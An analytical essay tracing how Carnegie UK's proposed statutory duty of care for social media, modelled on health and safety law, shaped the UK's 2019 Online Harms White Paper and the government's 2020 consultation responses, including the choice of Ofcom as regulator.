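# Carnegie UK's influence on the Online Harms White Paper and the government responses of 2020

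## What had Carnegie UK proposed before the White Paper?

Carnegie UK is a charitable foundation that the industrialist Andrew Carnegie set up in 1913 to improve the well-being of people in Great Britain and Ireland. From February 2018, the foundation, then called the Carnegie UK Trust, published a proposal to reduce harm on social media through a statutory duty of care. This is a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, set by an Act of Parliament and enforced by a regulator. On 8 April 2019 the British government put a statutory duty of care at the centre of its Online Harms White Paper. It revised its plans in an initial response to the public consultation in February 2020 and a full response in December 2020. The shared term alone is little evidence that Carnegie UK influenced the White Paper, because British law contains many duties of care, which differ in whom they protect, from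 what, and how much effort they require.

### The policy setting

A green paper is a government document that proposes ideas for consultation. A white paper usually comes later and sets out what ministers intend to do. The UK Government's *Internet Safety Strategy* (2017) was a green paper that relied largely on companies' cooperation. It described harms such as cyberbullying, trolling and sexting, and asked for views on a code of practice for social media, transparency reports and a levy on the industry.

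Seven months later, ministers accepted in the *Government response to the Internet Safety Strategy Green Paper* (2018) that online abuse persisted "despite a range of voluntary initiatives" and promised a White Paper as a first step to legislation. The UK Government's press release of 20 May 2018, *New laws to make social media safer*, added that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Home Office would write the White Paper together and that it would cover both legal and illegal harms.

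The phrase "duty of care" was in official use before Carnegie UK's first post on the subject, which matters for any later claim about who influenced whom. According to the May reply, the consultation survey, which ran from October to December 2017, asked organisations whether social networks owe a "duty of care" to take down or limit unsuitable posts and conduct, and 53 of them (95%) agreed. But the question was about clearing up bad content and did not mention a statute or a regulator.

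Lorna Woods, professor of internet law at the University of Essex and a former solicitor, wrote the proposal with William Perrin, a former civil servant who had been a driving force in creating Ofcom, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Woods and Perrin (2019) recount in *Online harm reduction* that they approached Carnegie UK in January 2018 and offered to write a series of posts without pay. Perrin was a trustee of the foundation by the time that paper appeared. Maeve Walsh, a Carnegie UK associate, supported the work from autumn 2018.

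In the first post, *Can Society Rein in Social Media?*, published on 27 February 2018, Perrin and Woods (2018) said only that a duty of care would "most likely" be at the heart of their model. Six more posts followed by 10 May, ten days before the government announced its legislation. A revision came out in January 2019, and the full reference paper, *Online harm reduction*, followed in April, just before the White Paper.

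### A duty modelled on workplace safety

Carnegie UK modelled its proposal on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 of the Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 gives weaker protection to other people whom the business may affect. The Act mentions some safety measures, such as safe machinery and training, but leaves employers to assess their own risks and decide how to address them. A regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigates incidents, approves codes of practice, serves notices on employers who fail to meet their duties and prosecutes as a last resort.

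Woods and Perrin kept almost all of this structure. Their draft clause would require every qualifying operator to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that users are "free from harm arising from its operation or use". Under a second part of the clause, people who do not use the service but may be affected by it must not be "appreciably harmed". Their example is a woman who finds that someone has posted revenge pornography of her on a site she has never joined.

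"Reasonably practicable" is narrower than "possible". An operator meets the test if it can show that the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to a small risk. The proposal covers reasonably foreseeable harm, meaning harm that a careful operator could have expected, so an operator does not breach the duty by failing to guard against a danger that nobody knew about. Harm to a user does not by itself prove that the operator took too little care.

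The ordinary law of negligence already contains a duty of care, but the case for a new statute is that most negligence claims against a social network would fail. Courts have been reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and they rarely hold a defendant liable for what third parties do. A claimant would also have to prove that the company's carelessness caused the particular injury. A regulator enforcing a statutory duty across the whole service would not have to prove this.

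Perrin and Woods considered other models before choosing a general duty of care. In telecommunications, Ofcom sets conditions that providers must meet, an approach that *Harm reduction in social media* (Perrin and Woods, 2018) describes as too "top-down" for a fast-moving sector. Broadcasting rules apply to individual items of content, which would be difficult at the scale of a social network. A general duty states the result and leaves the method to the company. *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care* (Perrin and Woods, 2018) notes that the 1974 duties still work in offices very unlike those of 1974, whereas detailed rules for social media would be impossible to write.

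Free speech was another reason Carnegie UK proposed a general duty rather than a list of banned content. Such a list tempts politicians to add to it and pushes companies towards deletion. A general duty names no type of speech for removal, and a company can go some way to meeting it with age checks, better reporting tools or design changes.

Carnegie UK's proposed duty of care would leave companies uncertain, because they cannot look up what is "reasonable" as they could a list of banned content. Woods and Perrin replied that regulators give guidance, and that Ofcom has protected television and radio audiences from "offensive and harmful material" since 2003. This answers the objection only in part, because Ofcom applies that standard to individual programmes from licensed broadcasters, and Woods and Perrin themselves thought this item-by-item method would not scale.

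### Why the operator is responsible

The central argument of *Harm Reduction In Social Media* (Perrin and Woods, 2018) is about design. It compares a social network to a privately owned public place, such as an office, a bar or a theme park. The owner of a bar is responsible for the lighting, the stairs and the number of staff on the door, but not for every remark made in it. Much of the debate in 2018 was about whether a social network is a publisher, responsible for every post, or a neutral carrier, responsible for almost none. Perrin and Woods rejected both descriptions as a poor fit.

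On a social network the equivalents are the terms of service, the software, and the money spent on enforcing the terms and maintaining the software. Woods and Perrin drew on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who observed in 1999 that computer code works as the architecture of the internet, permitting some conduct, making some easier and preventing some altogether. In their view, because the company chooses the code, it should be responsible for any foreseeable risk that results, much as a factory should pay for its pollution. This leads to systems-based regulation, which deals with how a service is designed and run rather than with individual posts.

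The summary of the 2019 paper overstates the role of companies when it attributes "everything that happens" on a service to corporate decisions, since users write the posts. The body of the paper more carefully describes design that "nudges" people.

Carnegie UK admitted that most studies of social media and harm showed correlation at best. It therefore relied on the precautionary principle, in a version that a British government group on risk assessment had published in 2002. Under that version, regulators should act when there is good reason to believe that harm may occur and science cannot settle the matter in time. This justifies some regulation of a risky activity, but leaves the regulator to judge how much a company should spend on a risk that nobody can yet measure.

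### Which harms, and what the regulator does

Carnegie UK proposed that Parliament name the main harms in the statute and leave the list open. The 2018 posts already had the six headings that remained in 2019: threats, economic harm, harm to national security, emotional harm, harm to young people, and harm to justice and democracy. Several of these cover content or conduct that is legal but harmful, meaning it breaks no law but may hurt people who encounter it. Emotional harm, for instance, would count even if it fell well short of psychiatric injury, as when hundreds of strangers each send the same person one insult.

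The regulator, for which the authors favoured Ofcom, would then run what they called a harm reduction cycle. Perrin and Woods (2018), in *How would a social media harm regulator work?*, set out the steps:

1. The regulator drafts a template for measuring harm (its scope, quantity and impact) and consults the public and the companies on it.
2. Each company measures harm on its own service and publishes the result, which becomes the baseline.
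3. The company publishes a plan. It lists what it has already changed, what it will change later, how long the effect should take and how far it expects each harm to fall. Users, victims' groups and the regulator comment.
4. After an interval the company measures again. If harm has fallen, it builds on what worked. If harm has risen or stayed level, it must plan again, and the regulator may decide that the company is in breach.

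The law Carnegie UK proposed would not require companies to monitor everything users post; sampling would be enough. Companies that failed to cooperate would face enforcement notices and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Carnegie UK also discussed imprisoning directors and blocking whole services in extreme cases, but was wary of both because of the effect on free speech.

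They wrote that "the regulator must not be a censor", and under their scheme it would never rule on individual posts. But the 2019 paper says that companies would measure "artefacts" that the regulator's code treats as likely to cause harm, and these include types of content as well as software features. The regulator would therefore still form a view of which categories of lawful speech are harmful.

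### The loose floorboard

Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2019) gave their clearest illustration after the White Paper, in their summary response of June 2019, *The Online Harms White Paper*. They imagined an employer who sees a floorboard sticking up. The employer has it fixed because it is a hazard, without first asking whether someone will break a leg or merely twist an ankle.

The same reasoning applies to recommender algorithms, which pick the next video or post for each user. Woods and Perrin had singled out YouTube's as a concern. Carnegie UK's *Response to Competition and Markets Authority Call for Comments* (2019), written that July for the competition regulator, says that because advertising revenue depends on engagement, the system rewards whatever engages people, and this draws out increasingly extreme material on the topic the user began with.

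Suppose a video service finds that teenagers who watch one clip about dieting soon receive clips that praise starvation. The operator knows that its ranking system leads young users from mild material to dangerous material, and that is the hazard. It need not predict whether a given viewer will develop an eating disorder, harm herself or just feel miserable for a week. It samples viewing sessions and finds that, say, four in every hundred reach such clips. It then gives less weight to watch time in teenagers' recommendations, adds a control that resets them, and samples again. The cycle is working if the figure drops to one in a hundred, but if it stays at four, the operator has to try something else, and the regulator will ask why cheap measures were not in place from the start. Switching off recommendations for everybody would probably fail the test of what is reasonably practicable, because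 it would cost a lot and add little safety.

The model is attractive because no one in this example has ordered the removal of a video, but the comparison with a floorboard makes it look better than it is. Fixing a loose board takes away nothing useful, whereas the same ranking system also brings people things they are glad to find, and turning it down affects harmless speech as well.

### What changed between 2018 and 2019

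| | Posts of 2018 | Papers of January and April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of service | More than about 1,000,000 users | Any size, with demands in proportion |
| Messaging | Mostly outside | Large or public groups inside, one-to-one messages outside |
| Search engines | Outside | Undecided |
| Press and broadcasters | Outside | Outside |
| Fraud | Inside | Inside |
| People protected | Users | Users and others whom the service affects |
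| Individual right to sue | Yes, for systemic failings | No |
| Codes of practice | Not yet part of the cycle | Drawn up or approved by the regulator |

Early versions of the proposal had a size limit. Under the March 2018 outline, platforms with fewer than a million members would only have had to survey harm each year and publish a plan. In May, *Which social media services should be regulated for harm reduction?* (Perrin and Woods, 2018) made having "more than, say, 1,000,000" users one of the conditions for being regulated at all. The limit had gone by January 2019, when Woods and Perrin (2019) explained in *Internet Harm Reduction* that children can come to terrible harm on small networks and that even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow food hygiene rules.

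In May 2018 the government promised legislation on "the full range of online harms". Carnegie UK said that people it consulted then asked why its scheme was so much narrower, so on scope it was following ministers.

Woods and Perrin changed their position on messaging after watching the services grow. WhatsApp groups could hold 256 people and Telegram groups 100,000, and strangers could find and join some of them, so it was hard to keep calling all such communication private. Woods and Perrin remained undecided about search engines, which also show people what a company's software selects, but whose users hardly interact with one another. They said they had lacked the resources to think the matter through.

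Carnegie UK's proposals excluded the press and broadcasters because they already had their own regulation, and in June 2019 Woods and colleagues said that readers' comments on news sites should be excluded too. The proposals covered fraud from the start. The 2018 list included "financial misconduct" under economic harm, and the reference paper argued at length for covering fraud, citing a parliamentary committee's finding that online fraud had become the most common crime in England and Wales, at an estimated cost of £10 billion.

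Carnegie UK dropped its proposal for a right to sue because, with little legal aid available, few people could have afforded to use it, and a stream of individual claims would have turned the attention of companies and courts back to single cases. It instead proposed a "super-complaint", which would let approved advocacy groups bring evidence of a systemic failing to the regulator.

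## What did the White Paper take up, and what did it do differently?

The core duty in the UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019) is close to Carnegie UK's, including the test of how much effort a company must make. Jeremy Wright, then Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and Sajid Javid, then Home Secretary, presented it to Parliament on 8 April 2019. Woods and Perrin welcomed it that day, in Carnegie UK's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019), as a "powerful, systems-based proposal". Ten weeks later, after studying the detail, they were much less sure that it was systems-based.

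### The duty

| | Carnegie UK's proposal | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Core duty | Ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that users are free from harm | Take reasonable steps to keep users safe and tackle illegal and harmful activity (3.1) |
| People who do not use the service | Must not be "appreciably harmed" | Companies must prevent harm to them as a direct consequence of activity on the service (3.3) |
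| Unknown dangers | Only reasonably foreseeable harm counts | The regulator considers whether the harm was foreseeable (5.6) |
| Effort | "Reasonably practicable", from the 1974 Act | "Reasonably practicable", credited to health and safety law (5.7) |
| Liability for users' posts | Not the main tool; networks are neither publishers nor neutral carriers | Not the main tool; governance and risk management matter more (6.16) |
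| Complaints by advocacy groups | Super-complaints to the regulator | Consultation on super-complaints (3.27) |

The match on non-users extends to the example, since paragraph 3.3, like Woods and Perrin, mentions victims of revenge pornography.

Paragraph 6.16 is closest to Carnegie UK's reasoning. Under the European Union's e-Commerce Directive, a platform is liable for illegal content that users post only if it knows about the content and fails to remove it promptly. Ministers had reviewed this rule and rejected making platforms liable as publishers, because companies would have to check every post before it went up. They also concluded that a stricter rule on illegal posts would not cover content that is harmful but legal, and would not push companies towards "systemic improvements in governance and risk management".

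The important difference in wording is that Carnegie UK's draft clause covered harm arising from the "operation or use" of a service, which includes its ranking system and reward features, while the White Paper's duty concerns harm "caused by content or activity" on a service. Woods and colleagues objected in June 2019 that the government had not explained why platforms are responsible, and so had left unclear what platforms must do.

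Carnegie UK's *Response to The Online Harms White Paper* (2019), the longer submission that followed, added that ministers had not asked companies for a thorough risk assessment to share with the regulator. Paragraphs 5.6 and 7.3 of the White Paper do contain most of the substance, since they would make every company understand the risks of its service and act on them. But without a written assessment, the regulator would find it hard to challenge a company's view of its own risks.

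Woods and colleagues also complained that the government mentioned "safety by design" in paragraph 8.1 without elaborating. They seem to have missed paragraphs 8.11 to 8.16, where the government promises a framework to help companies build safety into new products. Still, the framework's suggested contents are mostly clear rules on acceptable content, systems to detect bad content, easy reporting and restraint in collecting personal data. The White Paper deals with recommender systems elsewhere. Under paragraph 7.30, companies would have to stop their algorithms from favouring "extreme and unreliable material" to hold users' attention, and under paragraph 3.22, the regulator would be able to ask how algorithms choose content for children.

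The government kept mainly the measurement part of Carnegie UK's harm reduction cycle. Companies would report each year on how common harmful content was and what they were doing about it. The detailed list in paragraph 3.17 is mostly about moderation: how many reports users made, how many led to action, and which tools found or blocked content. Under paragraph 6.4, a company has to produce an action plan after the regulator alleges a breach, whereas Carnegie UK had wanted every company to publish one routinely.

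The government also wanted more evidence before regulating. Carnegie UK's precautionary principle allowed action before the science was settled, whereas the government promised in paragraph 4.5 that the regulator "will not impose new requirements where there is no evidence of harm". These positions are compatible if early evidence counts as evidence of harm, but the government did not adopt the precautionary principle as a general basis for regulation.

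### Twenty-three harms and eleven sets of expectations

Carnegie UK had proposed six broad headings of harm. The White Paper lists 23 harms in a three-column table. Thirteen have "a clear definition", such as terrorist content, modern slavery and revenge pornography. Eight have a less clear definition, including trolling, disinformation and intimidation. The last two concern children who see pornography or other unsuitable material.

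Woods and colleagues thought the White Paper's split between clearly and less clearly defined harms was unhelpful, since even a well-defined offence has borderline cases. They wanted companies to look at how harm arises on their services. But ministers had a reason for the split. Paragraph 3.5 sets stricter requirements for clearly illegal harms than for legal but harmful content, which gives lawful speech some protection. The White Paper also describes its list of harms as "neither exhaustive nor fixed" (paragraph 2.2).

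Carnegie UK objected more strongly to the codes of practice. Chapter 7 of the White Paper lists what the government expected the regulator to include in them for each of eleven types of content. Carnegie UK thought these lists contained too much notice and takedown. It suspected that ministers had written them to reassure lobby groups, but offered no evidence for that.

Carnegie UK also pointed out that companies would have to decide which type of content they were dealing with before they knew which code applied. If strangers sent a stream of racist messages to a local councillor, for example, this could be hate crime, harassment, cyberbullying or abuse of a public figure. The expected code on hate crime covers which content companies should find proactively and how fast they should remove it, while the one on harassment focuses on tools to mute and block people and to report many messages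 at once. Carnegie UK preferred codes on processes, such as risk assessment, that would apply however the content was classified.

The White Paper is less one-sided than this criticism suggests. The general list in paragraph 7.5 begins with safety by design and includes clear terms of use, appeals and regular evaluation. Eight of the eleven specific lists also mention safety by design. But Carnegie UK was right about the emphasis. Four of those eight lists (child sexual abuse, terrorism, serious violence and hate crime) give safety by design a single line, while they go into detail about removing or blocking content, disabling accounts and passing evidence to the police.

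Wright's own summaries of the duty differed. Parallel Parliament's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019) records him telling the House of Commons on 8 April that companies must "do what is reasonable to prevent harmful material from reaching those users", which describes a duty about content. On 8 May he gave evidence at the hearing published as the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019). In an answer that Woods and colleagues quoted, he denied that companies would have a duty to comply with the codes. He said they would have "a duty to comply with that duty of care", and the regulator would hold them to account for it.

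This agrees with paragraph 3.6, which applies the duty even where no code exists. Paragraph 3.7 lets a company depart from a code if it can show that its own method will work at least as well. After the hearing and some meetings with officials, Carnegie UK accepted that the government had intended a systemic duty, and urged Wright to say so in a speech or statement as soon as the consultation closed. Wright's answer settled the legal position, but a cautious company would probably still follow the codes closely, because it would have to justify any other approach.

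### Ministers' control and monitoring

The government would have more control over the codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse than over the others. Paragraph 3.10 would let it direct the regulator on their content, and the Home Secretary would have to sign them off. The regulator would not normally let companies depart from these two codes. The government justified this by citing the threat to national security and to children's physical safety.

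Carnegie UK opposed any such role for a minister in codes about speech, "even the most extreme and harmful speech". It said the government proposed to draft some codes itself, which was true only of the interim versions that ministers planned to publish later in 2019. The regulator would draft the permanent ones. But the objection applies whoever drafts the codes, because a minister who must approve a code can refuse it until the regulator changes it.

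Carnegie UK also feared that the interim codes would set a pattern of narrow rules on content before a regulator existed. It wanted a "shadow" regulator to start the work with companies and civil society before the law was in place, and cited fertility treatment as a precedent. In 1985 two medical bodies founded a voluntary authority to license clinics, six years before the statutory regulator began issuing licences.

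Carnegie UK had thought it enough for companies to monitor by sampling what users post. The White Paper rules out general monitoring of all communications but argues for targeted monitoring where national security or children's safety is at risk (paragraph 3.12). It goes further in its lists for violence and hate crime, which call for guidance on what companies should "proactively identify". Woods and colleagues worried that this would mean filters on uploads. That was reasonable, since a company can hardly find hateful posts before anyone reports them without scanning many lawful ones. The White Paper partly addresses the concern by exempting private channels from any requirement to scan (paragraph 4.7), but the government was still consulting on what "private" meant.

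### Which companies

The White Paper's duty would cover any company that lets users share or discover user-generated content, or interact with each other (paragraph 4.1). Paragraph 4.3 lists forums, charities, file-sharing sites, cloud hosts and shops with customer reviews, and the executive summary adds messaging services and search engines. Carnegie UK had not decided whether to include search engines, and had excluded one-to-one messages.

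Carnegie UK noted on publication day that the White Paper's scope was "broader than that we proposed". It did not object, because health and safety law also covers every workplace, not only the dangerous ones. By June it was asking for clearer boundaries and for the regulator to begin with the bigger risks in new social media. The White Paper already partly met the second request. Under paragraph 5.5, the regulator would first check the companies that posed the biggest and most obvious risks, and would mostly advise the others and react to concerns.

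### Fraud, misogyny and harm to democracy

Paragraph 2.4 of the White Paper excludes harms to organisations, "as opposed to harms suffered by individuals". This rules out most competition and intellectual property cases and the "organisational response" to many cases of fraud. The exclusion is narrower than Woods and colleagues suggested when they wrote that the government "explicitly rules out including economic harm". It does not apply to a pensioner who loses her savings to a romance scam, because she is an individual. Other exclusions in the same paragraph might apply to her, because they cover individuals' losses from data protection breaches and from hacking.

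Carnegie UK's worry about fraud was better founded than the way it expressed it. The White Paper leaves fraud out of its 23 listed harms, and paragraph 2.4 points to the Joint Fraud Taskforce, a partnership of banks, police and government, as the body dealing with it. A regulator reading this would probably have left scams alone, even though the list was open and allowed it to act on them.

Carnegie UK also argued that harm to organisations usually ends up harming people, and that fraud does more than financial harm to its victims. It cited a finding that people defrauded in their own homes are 2.5 times more likely to die or go into residential care within a year. Some of that difference may be because fraudsters target frail people.

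Carnegie UK's complaint about misogyny was narrower and accurate. The White Paper discusses online misogyny under harassment and describes how it silences women, but omits it from the types of hostility listed under hate crime, which are race, religion, sexual orientation, disability and transgender identity. Carnegie UK said ministers had promised to begin making misogyny a hate crime.

Carnegie UK also signed a joint statement with six other organisations, calling on the government to do more about harms to democracy. Five of the six were Demos, Doteveryone, the Fawcett Society, Glitch and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The full response lists the Jo Cox Foundation as the sixth, but the 1 July notice (Carnegie UK, 2019) lists Privacy International. The response is probably right, because *Carnegie UK Trust joins joint action on online harms* (Walsh, 2020) includes the foundation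 among the groups that had "again" worked together.

In its summary of the statement, Carnegie UK grouped disinformation, manipulation of what people see, and abuse of public figures, especially women, as threats to democracy. It argued that companies' design decisions make all three worse, and that abuse drives its targets out of public debate.

The White Paper includes disinformation and intimidation in its table of harms, and chapter 7 has sections on disinformation and on abuse of public figures. Carnegie UK therefore overstated the problem when it called threats to democracy a "notable omission". The gap is in the duty of care. The government said it wanted to tackle activity that undermines trust and shared rights, but the duty in paragraph 3.3 protects only users and "other persons". A false story that slightly misleads millions of voters may do no identifiable harm to any one of them,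 so it is unclear whether a company would have to act.

### Carnegie UK's own bill

In December 2019, with no government bill in sight, Carnegie UK published one. Carnegie UK's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill* adds online harms to the Communications Act 2003, the law that gives Ofcom most of its powers, in about 60 clauses. The explanatory notes list how it differs from the White Paper:

- It spells out the duty of care in statutory language and names Ofcom as regulator, a choice the government had left open.
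- The Home Secretary may comment on codes but has no power to make them.
- It covers harms to consumers, businesses and society at large, as well as misogyny.
- It seeks to exclude the traditional media and readers' comments on their sites.
- It creates an advisory board and a technical committee.

The bill would also forbid Ofcom to require general monitoring.

Section 5 shows what Carnegie UK had meant by codes on processes. Six of its eight codes deal with risk assessment, transparency, risky design features, how users discover content, tools for self-protection, and complaints. The other two cover child sexual abuse and national security. Carnegie UK acknowledged in the notes that these two are about types of content, and justified them by the severity of the harm. It therefore accepted separate codes on the two subjects where the government wanted most control, but disagreed with the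 government about who should write them.

### Does a duty of care suit speech?

Carnegie UK wanted a clearer duty of care, but some critics did not want one at all. Jim Killock, director of the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, warned in its *DCMS publishes White Paper on Internet Safety and Online Harm* of "state regulation of the speech of millions of British citizens". He expected the duty to cover legal content that somebody considered risky, whether or not it was.

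In June 2019 the group held a workshop with the Oxford Internet Institute, Index on Censorship and two other organisations. Nash (2019), in *Online Harms White Paper – "Duty of care not the right approach" experts agree*, reported that participants agreed unanimously that a systematic approach was needed and that a duty of care was not the right one. Many thought the concept "does not translate well from the offline to the online context". *Online Harms White Paper Roundtable*, the record of the event, calls the duty "a vague concept". The result carries some weight because the guests ranged from social media platforms to child rights groups, but at least one of the hosts had already publicly opposed the plan.

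Index on Censorship's *Legal analysis of the impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2022) made the legal version of the argument against the later bill. It held that a duty taken from health and safety law cannot apply to online speech, because nobody can lawfully moderate speech without judging the speaker's intention and the context. "I'm going to kill you" may be a threat, a joke between friends or a line from a play, whereas an inspector can tell that a frayed cable is dangerous without asking who installed it.

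Under paragraph 5.12 of the White Paper, the regulator would have to protect privacy and freedom of expression, and make sure that companies did not become so averse to risk that they limited public debate. Users could also appeal against removals. In *The DCMS Online Harms Strategy must 'design in' fundamental rights*, Open Rights Group acknowledged that free expression was a stated value, but found no explanation of how companies would avoid damaging it. That criticism overlooks the right of appeal, though an appeal helps only after a company has taken something down.

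Woods replied for Carnegie UK in December 2019, in *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society. The Convention's right to private life also covers psychological integrity, and states sometimes have to protect people from one another. So human rights law does not limit protection to physical injury.

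Woods's main argument follows a post through four stages: creation, dissemination, engagement by other users, and deletion. Most of Carnegie UK's proposals apply to the first three stages and do not depend on a post's point of view. If a company removes the button for sharing a post, users can still copy the text and send it on, so any restriction is slight. Freedom of speech does not include a right to the largest possible audience. Deletion is the last resort, and Woods considered filters at upload even more severe, because they act before anyone has seen the post. She distinguished filters that match known images of child abuse from filters that try to block all rude words. She concluded that the duty could be justified, depending on the context and the safeguards.

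The argument is convincing for sharing buttons and weaker for ranking. Woods considered it neutral between viewpoints to steer users away from content that fact-checkers have found inaccurate, but the people who posted that content would dispute this. She also cited a report that YouTube had halved the number of times Americans viewed misinformation by changing its algorithm. That may be a good result, but a measure that can halve an audience is a substantial restriction even if every video stays online.

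Woods acknowledged that much would depend on what the regulator's codes required. In *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms* (Woods, 2019), the post that introduced the paper, she agreed with many of the critics that the White Paper put too much emphasis on notice and takedown. Her defence therefore fits Carnegie UK's version of the duty better than the government's.

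## What did the two responses of 2020 settle, and did they move towards Carnegie UK?

The White Paper had left open who would regulate online harms. In 2020 the government chose Ofcom, as Carnegie UK had wanted. It also moved towards Carnegie UK on how regulation should work, by requiring risk assessments and by planning codes about companies' systems instead of types of content. It moved away from Carnegie UK on which harms the law would cover and how much control ministers would keep.

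### The choice of Ofcom

Carnegie UK first recommended Ofcom as the regulator on 10 May 2018. In *Who should regulate to reduce harm in social media services?*, Perrin and Woods (2018) argued that users were too weak to take on the companies alone, and compared four existing bodies. The British Board of Film Classification was already late launching age checks for pornography sites. The Advertising Standards Authority concentrated on advertisements, and such a large new task might damage that work. The Health and Safety Executive employed more than 800 scientists and analysts and knew how to regulate risk, but online industries were not its strength. Ofcom had 15 years' experience of digital issues, proven independence and about 790 staff, and was used to dealing with multinational companies.

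The other argument for choosing Ofcom over a new regulator was speed. Ministers had proposed Ofcom in December 2000, but it did not start work until the end of 2003, and setting it up cost £120 million in 2018 prices. In a later summary of its proposal, Carnegie UK warned that a new body would mean a three-year wait, "by which time the game might be up". Perrin knew Ofcom's strengths well because he had helped to create it, but this also meant he was not a neutral judge of them.

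The government was less decided in April 2019. In paragraph 5.15 of the White Paper, it weighed a new regulator, which would have a clear remit but cost more and take longer, against an existing one, which would start with credibility and experience. In paragraph 5.16, it called Ofcom "a strong candidate", but only as a stopgap while ministers set up a new body. The other interim option was a shadow body to prepare for the new regulator, which is close to what Carnegie UK asked for that summer.

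By the end of 2019 Carnegie UK was worried about delay. In October the government had promised a draft bill for consultation, and in December it dropped the promise. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat peer and former minister, decided to introduce his own bill. He too had a history with Ofcom, having served on the committee that examined the draft of the Communications Act 2003. In Carnegie UK's *Lord McNally Statement on Private Members Bill* (2019), he said he had prepared the bill with the foundation's help, to keep up "a momentum I fear may be lost".

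The bill had its first reading on 14 January 2020. It was a "paving" bill, which prepares for a later law. According to Carnegie UK's *Online Harms Reduction Regulator (Report) Bill Introduced in House of Lords* (2020), it had two main steps. Ofcom would begin preparatory work and report to Parliament, and the Secretary of State would then have to produce a draft bill based on that work. According to *This week's Techlaw News Round-Up* (2020) from the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), Ofcom's report would have to recommend a duty to keep users free from harm arising from a service's "operation or use", and a second duty towards people who do not use it. Both duties come from Carnegie UK's draft clause.

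Four weeks later, on 12 February, ministers announced in the *Initial consultation response* (2020) that they were "minded to" appoint Ofcom. They cited its experience of high-profile work, its relationships with large online companies and its experience of dealing with many small businesses through radio spectrum licensing. They also wanted to make quick progress and avoid further fragmentation among regulators. Most of this resembles the case Perrin and Woods made in 2018.

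That day, Carnegie UK (2020) welcomed the news as confirmation that Ofcom would be the regulator. This was premature, as Baroness Barran told the House of Lords on 13 February that the government had taken no final decision (Hansard, *Online Harms Legislation*, 2020). McNally replied by urging her to adopt his bill, and warned that in a few months she might have to report that Ofcom had done no preparatory work because it lacked money and a mandate. The government did not take up the bill, and UK Parliament's *Online Harms Reduction Regulator (Report) Bill* (2020), the official record, lists no version later than the one McNally introduced.

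Professional Security reported that Ofcom's interim chief executive, Jonathan Oxley, had meanwhile offered to consider voluntary steps before legislation. Ministers confirmed Ofcom as the online harms regulator on 15 December in the *Full government response to the consultation* (2020). By then they had a further reason to choose Ofcom, which had begun regulating British video-sharing platforms under separate rules on 1 November. They also stressed its experience in broadcasting of weighing protection from harm against free expression.

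Respondents to the consultation had not clearly favoured Ofcom, and the government acknowledged that views on a new or an existing body "were balanced". Eleven months after McNally's bill, the government told Ofcom in paragraph 3.10 to start preparing before Parliament had passed the law. Carnegie UK thus got the regulator it wanted and an official instruction to prepare, though without the deadlines and reports to Parliament that a statute could have imposed.

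### The initial response of February 2020

The consultation on the White Paper drew more than 2,400 replies from companies, academics, charities, rights groups, publishers and individuals. Many respondents were worried about free speech. In its initial response, the government said that regulation would focus on "the wider systems and processes" that platforms use to deal with harm, and would not force them to remove particular pieces of legal content.

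It then separated illegal content from content that is legal but harmful to adults more sharply than the White Paper had. Companies would have to remove illegal content quickly and use effective systems to minimise the risk of it appearing, with especially firm action on terrorism and child sexual abuse. Each company would decide which legal but harmful content to allow, set out its rules in clear terms and conditions, and enforce them consistently. Children would have stronger protection from both kinds of content.

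Under other safeguards for speech, users would be able to challenge removals, companies would have to be more open about what they took down and why, and the regulator would not rule on individual complaints. Ministers also said they did not expect a separate code of practice for each category of harm, which answered one of Carnegie UK's main objections from 2019.

Carnegie UK said the announcement "mirrors the detailed thinking" of Woods, Perrin and Walsh. It was pleased that the duty would operate at the level of systems and that ministers considered it compatible with free expression. It still wanted early powers for Ofcom and said it would keep pressing for a debate on McNally's bill.

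Graham Smith, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, was much less impressed. In SCL's *Online Harms Deconstructed* (2020), he compared the text with the White Paper line by line and called it "half-finished", with conclusions and "non-conclusions" side by side. The government had put off its decision on penalties for directors after press stories about them. It had also changed the wording on scope without explaining why. The White Paper covered services that let people "discover" content, and Smith inferred from the word's removal that search engines were now outside the law. The full response included them, so he was wrong, but his mistake supports his complaint about the drafting.

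Smith considered the split between legal and illegal content the most important change, and it did not obviously come from Carnegie UK. He thought it resembled a submission by Damian Tambini of the London School of Economics. Smith also asked what the regulator would do about lawful content. It might only check that a platform followed its own terms, or it might judge whether the platform had reduced harm, which would let it demand changes to recommendation algorithms and sharing tools. He wrote that the second reading would bring the regulator closer to Carnegie UK's proposals.

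### What the duty would require

Ministers had promised a full response for spring 2020 but did not publish it until December. It applied the duty of care to companies whose services host user-generated content that people in the UK can access. The duty also covered search engines and services that let users interact, publicly or privately, if at least one of those users is in the UK.

The government exempted email, text messages, voice calls, services that organisations use internally, and educational platforms already under safeguarding rules. It also exempted sites where users can only comment on or review what the site itself publishes or sells. Infrastructure such as internet providers and app stores stayed outside the duty. The duty would cover fewer than 3% of British businesses, compared with the February estimate of fewer than 5%. The basic duty had no size threshold, in line with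 Carnegie UK's position since January 2019.

Paragraph 2.2 defines content or activity as harmful if it creates "a reasonably foreseeable risk of a significant adverse physical or psychological impact on individuals". The definition moved towards Carnegie UK by including foreseeability, which had been central to Carnegie UK's model, and the word "psychological", which is broad enough to cover distress short of a psychiatric illness. But it requires a "significant" impact, which is a higher threshold than in Carnegie UK's draft clause, under which users were to be free from harm as far as reasonably practicable. It also excludes financial loss and harm to organisations or society, because it covers only "physical or psychological" impact "on individuals".

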